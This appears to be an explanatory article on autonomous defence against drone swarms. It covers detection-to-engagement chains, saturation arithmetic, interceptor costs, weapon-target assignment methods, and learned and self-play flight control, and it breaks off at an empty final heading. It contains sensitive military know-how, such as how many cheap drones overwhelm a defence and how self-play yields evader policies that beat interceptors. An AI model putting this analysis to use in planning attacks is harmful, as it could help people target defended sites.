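# Autonomous defence against drone swarms and the dual use of AI control systems

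## Drone swarms and the decisions a defence must make

Autonomous defence against drones uses software to find attacking drones, rank them and steer weapons onto them, with little or no human action for each one. Armed forces built most of their air defences for aircraft and missiles, which are large or fast, expensive, and seldom numerous. Small drones are slow, low-flying and cheap. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides have launched them in numbers that strain any crew handling them one at a time. Russia launched 433 at Ukraine in the night before 1 November 2026, according to the Ukrainian Air Force (NV, *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Russian military said it had shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night, a figure nobody could independently verify (ABC News, *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian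 drones a day*, 2026).

### What counts as a swarm

A drone swarm is several drones that coordinate with one another. By the drone-warfare researcher Zachary Kallenborn's test, drones belong to one swarm if they pursue the same objective and autonomously share information that affects their actions. They may fly miles apart, and their number doesn't matter. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls a hundred drones launched together on pre-programmed routes a large salvo. Headline writers tend to call any large raid a swarm, usually incorrectly.

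Iran's attack on Israel in June 2025 was a salvo of that kind. More than 100 drones flew some 1,700 kilometres, including Shahed-136s, propeller-driven drones made of foam and plywood that each carry a 40 to 50 kilogram warhead and destroy themselves on impact. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes how crews load each Shahed's route before launch. The drone generally cannot report back or receive a new route, so when fighter jets and missiles began shooting drones down, the rest flew on as before.

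To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* describes an attack by three Ukrainian drones, citing a 2025 Wall Street Journal report. An operator gives the group a zone to search and the command to engage. A reconnaissance drone maps the route for two drones carrying small bombs, and the software that links them determines which one drops its load and when. Three people run a mission that would otherwise take nine. Fink and Westlake (2026) describe the same division of labour in *NATO Drones*, with software picking the best-placed drone and an operator confirming the target. They develop such systems, so theirs is a vendor's account.

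Three drones make a very small swarm. Bob Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told the Journal that the Ukrainian operations fall short of what many would call a full swarm, which might mean hundreds of drones moving and reacting together. Ukrainian units had used up to eight at once, and the software company, Swarmer, had tested 25. One obstacle was that the drones at one stage exchanged so much data that they overloaded their own network. Kallenborn says that handling such exchanges is the main limit on swarm size.

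There is also a middle case, in which drones follow synchronised plans without communicating, which can look just like a swarm from the ground. In *Defining the Swarm*, written when NATO had no agreed definition, Haider and Schmidt (2022) concluded that an observer cannot tell whether coordinated movement comes from collective intelligence or from some other means of control. They advise defenders to treat drones that seem to operate together as a swarm until proven otherwise. This is sensible for a crew under attack, but it is a poor way to count how many real swarms have flown. The difference still matters to the defence because a drone on a fixed route stays fairly predictable, whereas a swarm can send a second drone at a target after the first has gone down.

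### One attack, step by step

The US Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) works out what it would take to defend a representative military base measuring five miles by five miles. Suppose forty small drones fly towards that base at 150 kilometres an hour, the cruising speed ABC News gives for Ukraine's long-range drones. The defenders must make a sequence of decisions that soldiers call a kill chain.

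They first have to **detect** the drones. Radar has the longest reach, a little over six miles, which at this speed gives just under four minutes of warning. Sensors that pick up the radio link between a drone and its operator reach about 2.5 miles, or 95 seconds, but they don't work if the drone flies a preset route or trails a fibre-optic cable. Low flight hides drones from radar, and radar can mistake birds or swaying trees for drones. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) therefore recommends mixing sensors, so that a cheap microphone or radio receiver points a camera or a precise radar at whatever it has picked up. Ukraine, for example, listens for Shahed engines with microphones on mobile-phone towers. Software usually makes the decision at this step, by raising an alarm when a signal looks enough like a drone. A more sensitive setting misses fewer drones but gives the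 crew more false alarms.

A single radar echo gives a position at one instant. To **track** a drone, defences always use software, which joins successive echoes into a running estimate of the drone's position and motion. A mortar shell's regular path is easy to predict, but a small drone can hover and then dart off. With forty drones close together, the software must also match each echo to the right drone, and a mistake can assign one drone's history to another.

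Next the defence must **identify** each tracked object as hostile, friendly, civilian, or not a drone at all. Cameras help to establish the model, except in fog, rain or cloud, and software can compare an object's speed and altitude with a catalogue of known drones. Image-recognition software speeds up the comparison in some systems, but a person usually makes the final judgement. In Ukraine both armies fly the same commercial models, so even a correct model name may not show which side a drone belongs to. The Russian raid of 1 November included Gerbera and Parodiya drones, which can serve as decoys. A decoy with no warhead is still hostile, so a commander needs more than the label "hostile" to decide whether to use a missile against it.

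To **assign** is to decide which effector engages which drone. An effector is anything that stops a drone, such as a gun, a missile, a jammer, a laser or another drone. The main unknowns are where each attacker is going and what it carries. In the budget office's design, algorithms in the command system help the base commander allocate the weapons. A crude rule such as "nearest first" also works to a limited extent.

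Something then has to **guide** the effector to its target. Missiles steer automatically, using sensors on board or on the ground, while Ukrainian pilots have steered small drones into Russian surveillance drones using live video. An interceptor drone has to be faster than its target, which may also turn. Some interceptors can take a new target after launch, so assignment can continue during guidance.

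Effectors **stop** drones in different ways. A jammer that breaks the control link may make the drone return home or hover, but only after a delay in which a spy drone can finish its work. A collision or explosion drops debris on whatever lies below. People commonly give the order to fire, and software or a fuze handles the last instant. Afterwards the defenders must judge whether the attack worked and whether to fire again. This can be difficult because a drone hovering due to jamming looks much like one hovering as part of its mission.

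### Saturation

All of this takes time, and the attackers use it up. Saturation is the point at which more drones arrive than the defence can engage before they hit. A rough formula shows what governs it. Let *T* be the time available for shooting, *s* the time that one effector needs per engagement, *m* the number of effectors and *p* the chance that an engagement succeeds. The defence can then stop about

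*p* × *m* × *T* / *s*

drones, and the rest get through.

Against the same forty drones, a defence might have four launchers that each need twenty seconds per engagement (an invented figure). Radar gives about 227 seconds of warning. If identification and approval take the first minute, each launcher can complete eight engagements, 32 in all, so eight drones get through even if every shot hits. If one shot in five misses, about fourteen get through. Without the minute for identification and approval, each launcher can complete eleven engagements, for a total of 44, which is more than the number of drones. Much of the military case for automating the chain rests on this time saving. The calculation does not include whether the extra twelve shots are aimed at the right objects, which the minute was meant to establish.

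Each type of effector changes different terms in the formula. A laser never runs out of ammunition, but it must hold its beam on one drone at a time, for tens of seconds by the budget office's estimate. Pettyjohn and Campbell think high-power microwaves, which disable electronics, are the only technology that can bring down a large swarm of small drones at once. But their range is only a few kilometres, and the pulse can also damage friendly equipment. Launchers can also run out of ammunition, and cheap decoys make this happen sooner. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank quoted in Scientific American, think such raids are meant as much to wear down the defence as to hit targets.

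Saturation differs from ordinary leakage, though people often confuse the two. Thomas Withington, an air-defence specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, told the Associated Press that as a rule of thumb 10% of drones get through. That describes a defence that is not yet saturated, where doubling the number of drones doubles the number of hits. Beyond saturation, nearly every additional drone gets through, so a defence with a good record against fifty drones may do very badly against a hundred. The budget office accepts that a large enough attack could overwhelm even the most heavily equipped of its five designs, which has four radars, four interceptor systems, twelve fixed jammers and sixteen handheld ones.

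### What each shot costs

A defence can also lose by paying too much for each success. Scientific American puts a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000, which is plausible but is a journalist's estimate with no costing behind it. The price of a missile for the Patriot, the American long-range air-defence system, is much more certain because it appears in budget documents. *Patriot PAC-3 Missiles To Arm Navy Arleigh Burke Class Destroyers* (Trevithick, 2026) reports unit costs from the US requests for fiscal year 2027 of $5.3 million for the Army's version of the current missile and $4.05 million for the Navy's. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Seeks 2798 Patriot PAC-3 MSE Interceptors* gives an Army request of $12.2 billion for 2,798 missiles, or about $4.4 million each. These figures support the commonly reported price of "at least $4 million", and mean that one missile costs as much as 81 to 265 Shaheds.

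The third familiar figure, about $2,500 for a Ukrainian interceptor drone, is less certain. Pettyjohn and Campbell say that drones built to stop other drones tend to cost more than simple rockets, which they price at under $20,000, and less than most missiles. The two prices may well refer to different kinds of drone, since some are small and flown once by a nearby pilot, while others patrol for hours and return for reuse. If $2,500 is right, a defender could use eight interceptors against the cheapest Shahed and break even.

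Breaking even is a poor test of a defence, however, because a $4 million missile that saves a warship is worth its price. Pettyjohn and Campbell recognise this, but they object that nobody can keep firing such missiles at many cheap drones. Here stocks matter more than prices. Trevithick reports an agreement to raise annual production of the Patriot missile from 600 to 2,000. At the lower rate, firing one missile at each drone in the raid of 1 November would have used more than eight months of output in one night. Cheap interceptors ease that problem, but they still need something to find their targets. The budget office estimates that layered defences for one base would cost $74 million to equip and $5 million a year to support, with replacement every four or five years.

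### How software learns what to do

Engineers can write the rules for such a defence by hand or have software learn them. In machine learning, a *policy* is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. "Shoot the nearest drone" is a simple policy. A *neural network* can hold a far more complicated one. It passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by weights and adds up the results. The last layer's outputs stand for the possible actions. Training sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs improve.

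*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. For example, it can train a controller for a pair of lifts in an office building. The controller's *observation* is where the lifts are and which buttons people have pressed. Its *action* is the floor to which it sends each lift next. Its *reward* is minus one for every second that anybody waits. At first, its choices are close to random. When a series of choices leads to short waits, the training algorithm shifts the controller's weights to make similar choices more likely. The algorithm optimises the total reward over a whole day, so the controller can learn to send an empty lift to the ground floor at 8:55 am, before anyone has pressed a button.

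The reward should also count the waits of people whom no lift picks up, because otherwise a policy that never visited the top floor could score very well.

Tenants wouldn't put up with weeks of lifts moving at random, so engineers train the policy on a simulated building, where they can run thousands of days in a short time. But the simulation may be wrong. If simulated passengers arrive one by one and real ones come out of meetings in groups, the policy will do worse in the real building. Engineers call this loss in performance the simulation-to-reality gap.

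Air defence depends even more on simulation, because nobody can stage thousands of real raids. Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, trained a policy for the assignment step in simulation. The policy receives noisy estimates of the drones' positions and explosive power, along with each weapon's direction and readiness to fire, and chooses one drone for each weapon to target. Each hit on a protected zone gives a negative reward proportional to the drone's explosive power multiplied by the zone's value. Otherwise, the reward is zero. The weapons are too few and too slow to stop every drone, so the policy has to learn which ones to let through.

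The attackers in this simulation follow paths computed in advance and never react to the defence, so by Kallenborn's test they are a salvo rather than a swarm, despite the paper's title. Training a policy only on these attackers does not expose it to drones that change targets when others are destroyed.

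## Choosing which drones to stop first

Target assignment, the matching of effectors to drones, also determines which drones get through when a defence cannot stop them all. A rule such as "nearest first" does not account for what each drone is about to hit or whether another interceptor is already chasing it. Operations researchers have looked for better rules since the 1950s, and most of their methods compute an assignment from a formula. Learned policies like the one Palmas trained are newer, and are worth using only if they outperform those methods.

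### Least expected damage

Most formal treatments try to minimise expected damage, meaning the average damage over many repetitions of the same attack. The standard form appears in the work of Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*. Each drone *j* has a value *V*ⱼ, which here stands for the harm it does if it arrives. Interceptor *i* has a probability *p*ᵢⱼ of stopping drone *j*. A drone gets through only if every interceptor sent against it fails. If the failures are independent, expected damage is

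Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)

where Π multiplies together the chances of failure of all the interceptors sent against drone *j*, and Σ adds up the results for all the drones. Each interceptor can go to only one drone, and the best assignment is the one that makes the total smallest.

Suppose two interceptors face two drones, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of stopping the drone it targets. One drone is heading for a site worth 10 and the other for a site worth 5. If the interceptors target different drones, expected damage is 10 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.5. If both target the first drone, its chance of getting through falls to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but the second drone is certain to hit, so expected damage is 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 and splitting the interceptors is better. But if the second site is worth only 1, expected damage is 3.3 with the interceptors split and 1.9 with both targeting the first drone,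 so the defence should leave the second drone alone.

The answer changes because a second interceptor sent at the same drone adds less than the first. The first one sent at the more dangerous drone removes 7 units of expected damage, but the second removes only 2.1, because the first has usually brought the drone down already. Sent at the other drone instead, the second interceptor would remove 0.7 times the value of the site that drone threatens, so the two options are equal when that site is worth 3. If interceptors succeeded only half the time, this break-even value would rise to 5, and sending both at the more dangerous drone would be as good as sending one at each, even in the original example. A defence that overestimates its hit rate will therefore tend to spread its interceptors too thinly.

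Somebody has to decide that one site is worth 10 and another 5, because the formula doesn't set these values. It also treats the certain loss of 5 as equal to an even chance of losing 10, which a commander guarding a single irreplaceable site might well reject.

*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of each weapon used to the expected damage. If an interceptor costs 3 on the same scale, it is not worth firing as a second shot that reduces expected damage by only 2.1.

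### Planning one round or several

The example so far is *static*: the defence makes all its choices at once. In the *dynamic* version, it assigns some interceptors, sees what happened, and then assigns more. Soldiers call this shoot-look-shoot. With the sites worth 10 and 5, the defence could fire one interceptor at the drone bound for the first site and wait. If it hits, the defence fires the other interceptor at the second drone, and expected damage is 1.5. If it misses, the defence fires the other at the same drone, and expected damage is 8. The average is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.45, compared with 4.5 for the best plan made in advance. Waiting for the first result therefore cuts expected damage by almost a quarter without any extra interceptors, but it takes time that a saturated defence doesn't have.

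Larger problems are hard because the number of possible assignments grows very quickly. With twenty interceptors and forty drones, there are about 10³² possible assignments. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every large case. Pytlak's group report that solving the formula in its direct form for 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes, far longer than the few minutes of warning a base might get.

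One successful approach, *column generation*, makes the problem much easier to solve by treating each possible group of weapons sent at one target as a single option with a known result. There are far too many options to list, so the solver starts with a few and finds the best combination of those. It then works out which missing options would improve the result, adds them, and repeats until none would. Finally, it resolves any fractional assignments, since an interceptor can't be divided. According to Pytlak and colleagues, recent methods of this kind handle static problems with more than 10,000 targets and weapons. For the dynamic version, where new targets appear at random, they propose planning a limited time ahead, acting on the first part of the plan, and solving the problem again as the situation changes.

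By definition, a learned policy cannot find a better solution than an exact solver on a static problem when both use the same numbers. But it could be faster, or do better where the formula leaves out something important, such as the time a gun needs to turn.

### A learned policy against a hand-written rule

Palmas simulated 50 drones attacking three protected zones worth 2, 5 and 10, with four effectors to stop them. The effectors must turn towards a drone before firing and recharge afterwards. Palmas tested the learned policy and a hand-written rule in 500 simulated attacks. With the rule, the drones did an average of 52.14% of the damage they would have done if all had reached their targets. The learned policy reduced this to 40.70%, about 22% less damage.

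That is a sizeable improvement, but the comparison is weak because the rule uses only the drones' current positions. The policy also receives past positions, from which it can infer where a drone is heading. The rule ranks drones by their distance from the zones, adjusted for each zone's value and size and for the drone's explosive power. It therefore gives the same priority to a drone flying towards the most valuable zone and an identical drone passing through the same point on its way elsewhere.

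The rule also seems to contain a mistake. The printed formula divides a drone's distance to each of the three zones by that zone's value and size, adds the results, and treats a low score as urgent. Because the results are added, dividing by value shrinks the influence of the valuable zones. The division would make sense if the rule used only the smallest result, because a valuable zone would then count as closer. With the settings in the paper, coming one metre closer to the zone worth 2 lowers a drone's score ten times as much as coming one metre closer to the zone worth 10. If the released code follows the printed formula, the rule gives the least valuable zone the most weight. This is consistent with Palmas's snapshot of the end of one attack, where more threats remain near the high-value zone under the rule than under the policy.

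Some of the gain probably comes from better handling of the effectors. The policy's inputs include where each effector points and whether it is ready to fire, while the rule uses neither. Effectors spent 67% of the time locked onto a target under the policy and 53% under the rule. An effector that keeps swinging between distant drones wastes time it could spend shooting. How much the extra time on target matters is uncertain, because Palmas found only a weak correlation between time on target and damage.

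The attackers also make the test easier because they never respond to the defence. The test attacks come from the same generator as the training attacks, so the result shows how the policy performs against the kind of attack it trained on. Palmas says real systems commonly use a stronger rule, which ranks drones by their distance to impact and the value of the zone they threaten. But the results compare the learned policy only with the distance rule and a policy that picks targets at random. They show that learning can beat one poor rule in one simulation, but they don't establish whether it can beat a good rule.

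### Computing a plan against a rational opponent

*Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* (Allen, August 2026), from the US military research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, takes a different approach. It computes the defenders' moves without machine learning, assuming that the intruders will make the best possible reply.

The central idea is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each side, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. If the defenders leave a gap on the left, a clever attacker goes left, so leaving the gap is not part of an equilibrium. A defence that plays its equilibrium strategy may miss chances to exploit an opponent's mistakes, but when one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can push the defence's result below the equilibrium value.

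Allen's defenders can't solve the full game, so a central computer repeatedly solves a simplified one. It first gives each defender a provisional target and projects everyone's flight a short way ahead. It then builds an approximate game around that projection. This game is easy to solve, and the defenders' aim in it is to end up well placed for an interception, while the intruders' aim is the opposite. The defenders follow the solution briefly, and then the computer starts again from the new positions. A defender may end up chasing a different intruder from its provisional target. A standard homing method takes over for the last moments.

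Each simulated attack had 8 to 12 intruders, 10 to 16 defenders, and 4 to 8 sites to protect. A defence counted as successful only if it intercepted every intruder and no site was hit. Allen compared the game method with two simpler ones. In the first, each defender chases the nearest intruder. The second, "coverage-aware" assignment, balances distance against the need for a defender on every intruder. It gives a large reward for assigning the first defender to an intruder and much smaller rewards for adding others, following the principle of diminishing returns from the worked example.

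| Method | Successful defences, non-evasive intruders | Successful defences, evasive intruders | Evasive intruders intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest intruder | 15.7% | 14.6% | 80.2% |
| Coverage-aware | 95.8% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Game-theoretic | 96.6% | 96.8% | 99.1% |

Against evasive intruders, the game method raised the success rate from 94.6% to 96.8%, or about eleven more successful defences in 500. Both methods faced the same 500 random attacks, and Allen calculates a 99.9% probability that the game method is really better in this simulation. Against non-evasive intruders, the gain is under one percentage point and the probability is 85.8%, which is suggestive at best.

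The jump from 14.6% to 94.6% is much larger, and it comes from the assignment rule alone, because the two simpler methods steer their defenders in exactly the same way. Chasing the nearest intruder sends several defenders after one drone while another gets through. The table also shows that an interception rate can be misleading. If a defence has an independent 80% chance of stopping each of ten drones, it will stop all ten only about one time in nine.

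The evidence for the game theory itself is weaker. The computer plans against intruders that watch the defenders and react, but the simulated intruders cannot see the defenders, and "evasive" means that they make swerves chosen before the attack begins. The 2.2-point improvement may come partly from planning ahead, since the simpler methods just point each defender at its target's current position. Testing the coverage-aware method with better steering would show how much of the improvement comes from the equilibrium.

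Allen acknowledges that the simulation is simplified. It is two-dimensional, and a central coordinator with unlimited communication gives all defenders complete and exact information about every aircraft. The defenders are also about 50% faster than the intruders. Allen left out faster intruders because defenders could only meet them head-on or from the side, at closing speeds that would make the simulated interceptions meaningless. Allen leaves sensors, realistic aerodynamics and reactive intruders to future work. Intruders also never outnumber defenders, so the study provides little evidence about saturation, when assignment is hardest.

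The definition of an interception is generous too. The simulation advances one second at a time, and at these speeds two drones could pass through each other between steps. To compensate, Allen enlarges the interception distance when a defender approaches smoothly from behind. By the published formula, a typical defender directly behind its target is credited with an interception from about 75 metres away, although its physical interception radius is only about three metres. This affects all three methods, so it distorts the absolute figures more than the comparison, and the 96.8% success rate in this simulation is not a forecast for a real base.

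### When the defence cannot see everything

*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (Pandey and Muniraj, 2026) drops the least realistic of these assumptions, perfect information. In its simulation, six fast defenders protect a zone against ten attackers. The chance of detecting an attacker falls with distance, and estimates of its position contain random errors. In each round, the method scores every detected attacker based mainly on how soon it could arrive, how close it is, how likely it is to break through, and how central it appears to be in the swarm's communication network. It then assigns targets to all the defenders together, and limits switching between targets so that defenders don't waste time turning back and forth.

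The defenders intercepted 99.9% of attackers over 5,000 runs with perfect sensing, and 85.6% with uncertain sensing. This 14-point gap is far bigger than the gap between Allen's two best methods, which suggests that better sensors may improve a defence more than a cleverer plan would. However, the simulations differ too much for a direct comparison.

Pandey and Muniraj also prove a guarantee, and its exact meaning is easy to overstate. It concerns the expected time until the defence has neutralised every attacker. Let *A* be the number of attackers, *D* the number of defenders, and Θ the minimum effectiveness of the defence in any round. Θ is the lowest chance that an engagement succeeds, multiplied by the smallest fraction of possible engagements that the defenders carry out. If there are at least as many attackers as defenders, the expected number of rounds after the first detection is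 at most

(*A* − *D*) / (Θ × *D*) + (1 + ln *D*) / Θ

The first term covers the phase when all the defenders are busy and attackers fall at a steady rate. The second covers the end, when there are fewer attackers than defenders and the last few take longer to clear. For ten attackers, six defenders and a Θ of 0.5 (an invented figure), the bound is about seven rounds. A companion result gives an upper bound on the expected wait for the first capture.

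The theorem bounds the time to clear the sky, but a drone may reach the site before then. The proof also assumes that Θ stays above some fixed positive number, which may not hold when sensing is poor. In their standard test conditions, Pandey and Muniraj estimate Θ at 0.155, which gives a bound of about 22 rounds. With a stricter detection threshold, the estimate drops to 0.001 and the bound grows to nearly 3,500 rounds, which is still valid but too long to reassure anyone at the site.

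In separate tests of 100 runs each, the defenders kept every attacker out of the zone in only 23% of runs under the standard conditions. This figure fell to 7% when the researchers replaced group matching with a greedy rule, which makes each match without regard to the rest. It stayed at 23% without the predictions of which attackers would break through. It was 26% without the network analysis, and also 26% when attackers were ranked by time alone, both well within random variation of the original result. The elaborate scoring therefore made no measurable difference to this figure, while coordinated matching roughly tripled it. Allen's results are similar, and together these findings are decent evidence that most of the benefit comes from assigning the team as a whole.

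### Asking a language model

Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, for the assignment step in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*. They had good reason to try this, since conventional solvers need a numerical weight for every consideration, such as distance, closing speed and the importance of the site, and weights that suit one attack may work poorly in another. A language model might balance these considerations from a description in words.

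In each round, the software writes a prompt with the distances, closing speeds, times to impact, threat levels, site priorities and previous assignment. The model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, returns a list that gives each interceptor a target. The software checks the list's format and queries the model again if the list makes no sense. After repeated failures, a conventional solver assigns the targets instead. Each query takes one to two seconds.

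The demonstration is a single two-dimensional scenario with ten interceptors and ten targets that fly in straight lines. All ten interceptions succeeded. Autenrieb and Ostermann report that conventional methods performed similarly and leave thorough benchmarking to future work.

This is very little evidence, and the design makes it hard to say what the model contributed. The published procedure takes its first assignment from the Hungarian algorithm, an exact method for matching problems in which each pairing has a fixed score. The model is then instructed to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly better. A program that returned the same list every time might have done just as well against targets that never turn. Newer models are much stronger than gpt-4o-mini, but using one would not fix this test, because the Hungarian algorithm already finds the best matching for a problem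 of this size in a tiny fraction of a second. Only the scores could still be improved.

A language model might be more useful before the assignment, turning a commander's spoken priorities into numbers that a solver can use and people can inspect. When the model weighs everything itself, the priorities are encoded in its network, where they are harder to inspect, and its short explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

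### What a fair test would need

None of these studies compares a learned policy with a strong computed method under equal conditions. Palmas's simulation would suit this comparison because its code is public and learning could help manage the turning and recharging of the effectors. The computed method should be a solver that plans a few seconds ahead and replans constantly, as Pytlak and colleagues propose. It should be given the time each effector needs to turn, and it should estimate where each drone is going from the same noisy position history that the policy receives. Because even an excellent assignment is useless if it arrives too late, both methods should have the same time to decide on the same hardware.

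On small cases, the test can include a comparison with the true optimum. Mammadov and colleagues did this for a method that works without a central computer. Each platform bids to use its own weapons where they would reduce the total cost most, and the platforms accept the best bids that don't conflict. With two to five targets and at most nine weapons, the researchers could check every possible assignment, and the method came very close to the best one after one or two rounds of messages. A similar check would show how much either competitor could still improve. If the solver is already within 1% of the optimum, a trained system can't do much better.

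The attacks should include kinds that were absent from the policy's training and that the solver's designers did not tune it for, above all drones that change course when a neighbour goes down. Both methods also depend on assumed hit probabilities, the solver in its formula and the policy in its training simulation. The testers should make those probabilities wrong on purpose and see which method's performance drops more. This would directly test the common claim that learned policies adapt better to the unexpected.

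The results should give both average damage and the share of attacks in which no drone got through, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. The test should also give every method the same interceptors with the same guidance, so that differences in assignment aren't confused with differences in steering. The structure of the problem suggests that learning would help most when effectors are slow to turn, attacks last several rounds and the solver has to simplify the problem heavily to finish in time.

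## Learned flight control for interception

Once target assignment has matched an interceptor to a drone, a controller has to steer the interceptor to its target. Missiles usually use a guidance law, a short formula that turns sensor measurements into steering commands. The simplest, pure pursuit, keeps the interceptor pointed at the target. Proportional navigation turns the interceptor in proportion to how fast the line of sight to the target is rotating, which puts it on course to meet the target instead of chasing it from behind.

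A learned controller replaces the formula with a policy, usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Many times a second, the network receives the interceptor's motion and an estimate of the target's motion, and outputs thrust and turning commands. The system usually keeps some conventional parts. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) found that a policy fed only raw camera detections never learned to intercept reliably, so they put a conventional tracking filter between the camera and the network.

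### What learning could add

Proportional navigation works best when the target's motion is predictable. If the target dodges, the interceptor is always correcting for a turn the target has already made. The formula also doesn't account for walls, nearby interceptors or the limits of a camera's view. A missile's seeker swivels to keep the target in sight during a turn, but a cheap drone with a camera fixed in its nose can lose sight of the target when it turns to follow the guidance command. Engineers can add a separate correction for each problem, whereas a learned policy can balance them all at once if its training reward includes them. A learned policy may also use more of the aircraft's agility, as learned racing drones already do.

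The simulations by van Hamersveld and colleagues support part of this case. With a noisy fixed camera, their policy caught 78% of quickly accelerating targets, compared with 62% for pure pursuit and 54% for proportional navigation. Against a steady target flying at 72 km/h, however, pure pursuit caught 91.8% and the policy only 70.2%. A Shahed on a preset route is much more like the steady target than the accelerating ones, so learning may add least against the drones that motivated the study. The policy had trained mostly on slower targets, and more training might close the gap. The researchers did not test either formula in real flight, so the comparison exists only in simulation.

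Camera-guided interception doesn't require learning. In *ISB-NMPC* (2026), a conventional controller steered a real interceptor by camera alone towards a target that another drone was towing at about 5 metres a second. The controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the aircraft.

### Self-play

A policy can only learn to catch a dodging drone if it trains against a simulated target that dodges. Researchers can script the target's evasive moves, but then the policy mostly learns to counter those particular moves. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026), a team of simulated interceptors trained against a scripted evader caught that evader in 65.2% of runs and the best learned evader in 3.5%.

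Self-play replaces the script with a second policy that also learns, and the two usually train in alternating rounds. Researchers freeze the evader's policy and train the pursuer against it, rewarding each catch and penalising crashes. Once the pursuer does well enough, they freeze its policy and train the evader, rewarding it for every moment it stays free and penalising it when it is caught. The pursuer then trains against the improved evader, and the cycle repeats. In some versions, both policies learn at the same time.

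A pursuer that always wins has little left to learn, so it keeps improving only if the evader improves too. This training therefore also produces a policy capable of getting past interceptors, even if the developers want only the pursuer. That affects whether such work counts as defensive.

In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026), the pursuer and the evader took turns improving. The pursuer learned to fly first and easily caught the evader, which still flew clumsily. The evader then learned to fly fast, and catches became rare until the pursuer found a new way to make them. This cycle repeated several times. By the end, the evader could dive, turn sharply, stop suddenly and feint, although nobody had programmed these moves.

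Training a pursuer and an evader against each other can also go in circles. If the evader escapes by diving, the pursuer learns to stay low. The evader then switches to climbing, and the pursuer learns to follow it up. After enough rounds, the pursuer may no longer be able to counter a dive, so diving works again and neither side has improved overall. The usual remedy is to keep old versions of each policy and train against a mixture of them, often with extra practice against those that still win.

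It is unclear how much training against old opponents helps. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained policies in three ways and scored each method by its win rate in its weaker role, pursuer or evader, against policies from the other methods. The win rate was 0.27 with training against only the latest opponent, 0.40 with an even mixture of old opponents, and 0.59 with extra practice against the hard ones.

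*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the time a pursuer kept the evader in view, and its results were less clear-cut. With training against only the latest opponent, the pursuer kept one fixed evader in view about 72% of the time a third of the way through training, but this fell to 54% in one run and 43% in another, which looks like forgetting. Yet this simple method had the best averages in both roles when every method had the same amount of practice. Tang's group compared only two training runs per method and Sánchez Roncero's only three, so neither ranking is very secure.

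### The gap between simulation and flight

Nearly all self-play happens in simulation, so a policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. In a real drone, measurements are noisy, commands take effect late and each motor responds slightly differently. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of jerky movements, which may be the best way to fly an idealised simulated drone but strain a real one's rotors and make it harder to control. Designers therefore often penalise abrupt commands during training, even though this makes the simulated results worse.

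Researchers also train policies on many slightly different simulations, a technique called domain randomisation. One simulated drone might be a little heavier, another might have weaker motors, and another might fly in gusty wind. A policy that copes with all of them can't rely on any exact value, so it should also cope with the real drone if that drone falls within the simulated range. But the training also makes the policy more cautious, and it may fly none of these drones as well as a specialised policy could. Van Hamersveld and colleagues accept that their heavy randomisation probably reduced performance, and they don't know whether they needed so much.

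Varying a simulation during training can't easily make up for physics that it leaves out. In *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics*, Anoruo, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained one interceptor in a simulation that treats a drone as a moving point and another in a simulation that models the whole aircraft, including its tilt, then tested both in the fuller simulation. The interceptor trained in the simpler simulation caught about 30% of intruders at speeds up to 8 metres a second, even though the researchers had varied that simulation to help its policies carry over. The other caught about 60%. Both interceptors were given only the direction to the intruder, not its distance, which is realistic for a camera. The intruders flew preset paths without reacting.

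After their flight tests, van Hamersveld and colleagues discovered a bug that had made turning about twice as hard in the training simulator as in reality, but the policy had flown anyway. A simulator error that makes training too hard is probably safer than one that makes it too easy.

### Nets in simulation only

Gavin and Bronz's team of three interceptors with nets is the furthest from real conditions, because the drones, nets and flights were all simulated. It also has the most impressive results. Over 10,000 runs, the learned team caught the best learned evader 88.4% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a variant of proportional navigation, or 20.0% for that variant with added collision avoidance.

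Most of that difference comes from crashes rather than from how well the drones steer towards a target. The variant was designed for a single interceptor, and without collision avoidance its drones flew into each other or out of the arena in about 70% of runs. With collision avoidance, pursuers still crashed in about 40% of runs. The result is good evidence that learning can teach a team of drones to avoid hitting each other, but weaker evidence that it finds better interception courses.

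The evader was also handicapped because it lost reward for leaving a box in the middle of the arena. The pursuers learned to push it against the edges of the box, where it risked capture rather than cross them. They seldom surrounded it, and more often one made a fast first attempt while the other two held back for a second attempt. A real attacker has no such box, but it has to reach a target, such as a power station, rather than only survive. This makes its path easier to predict and gives the defence a deadline.

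### A real pursuer and a simulated evader

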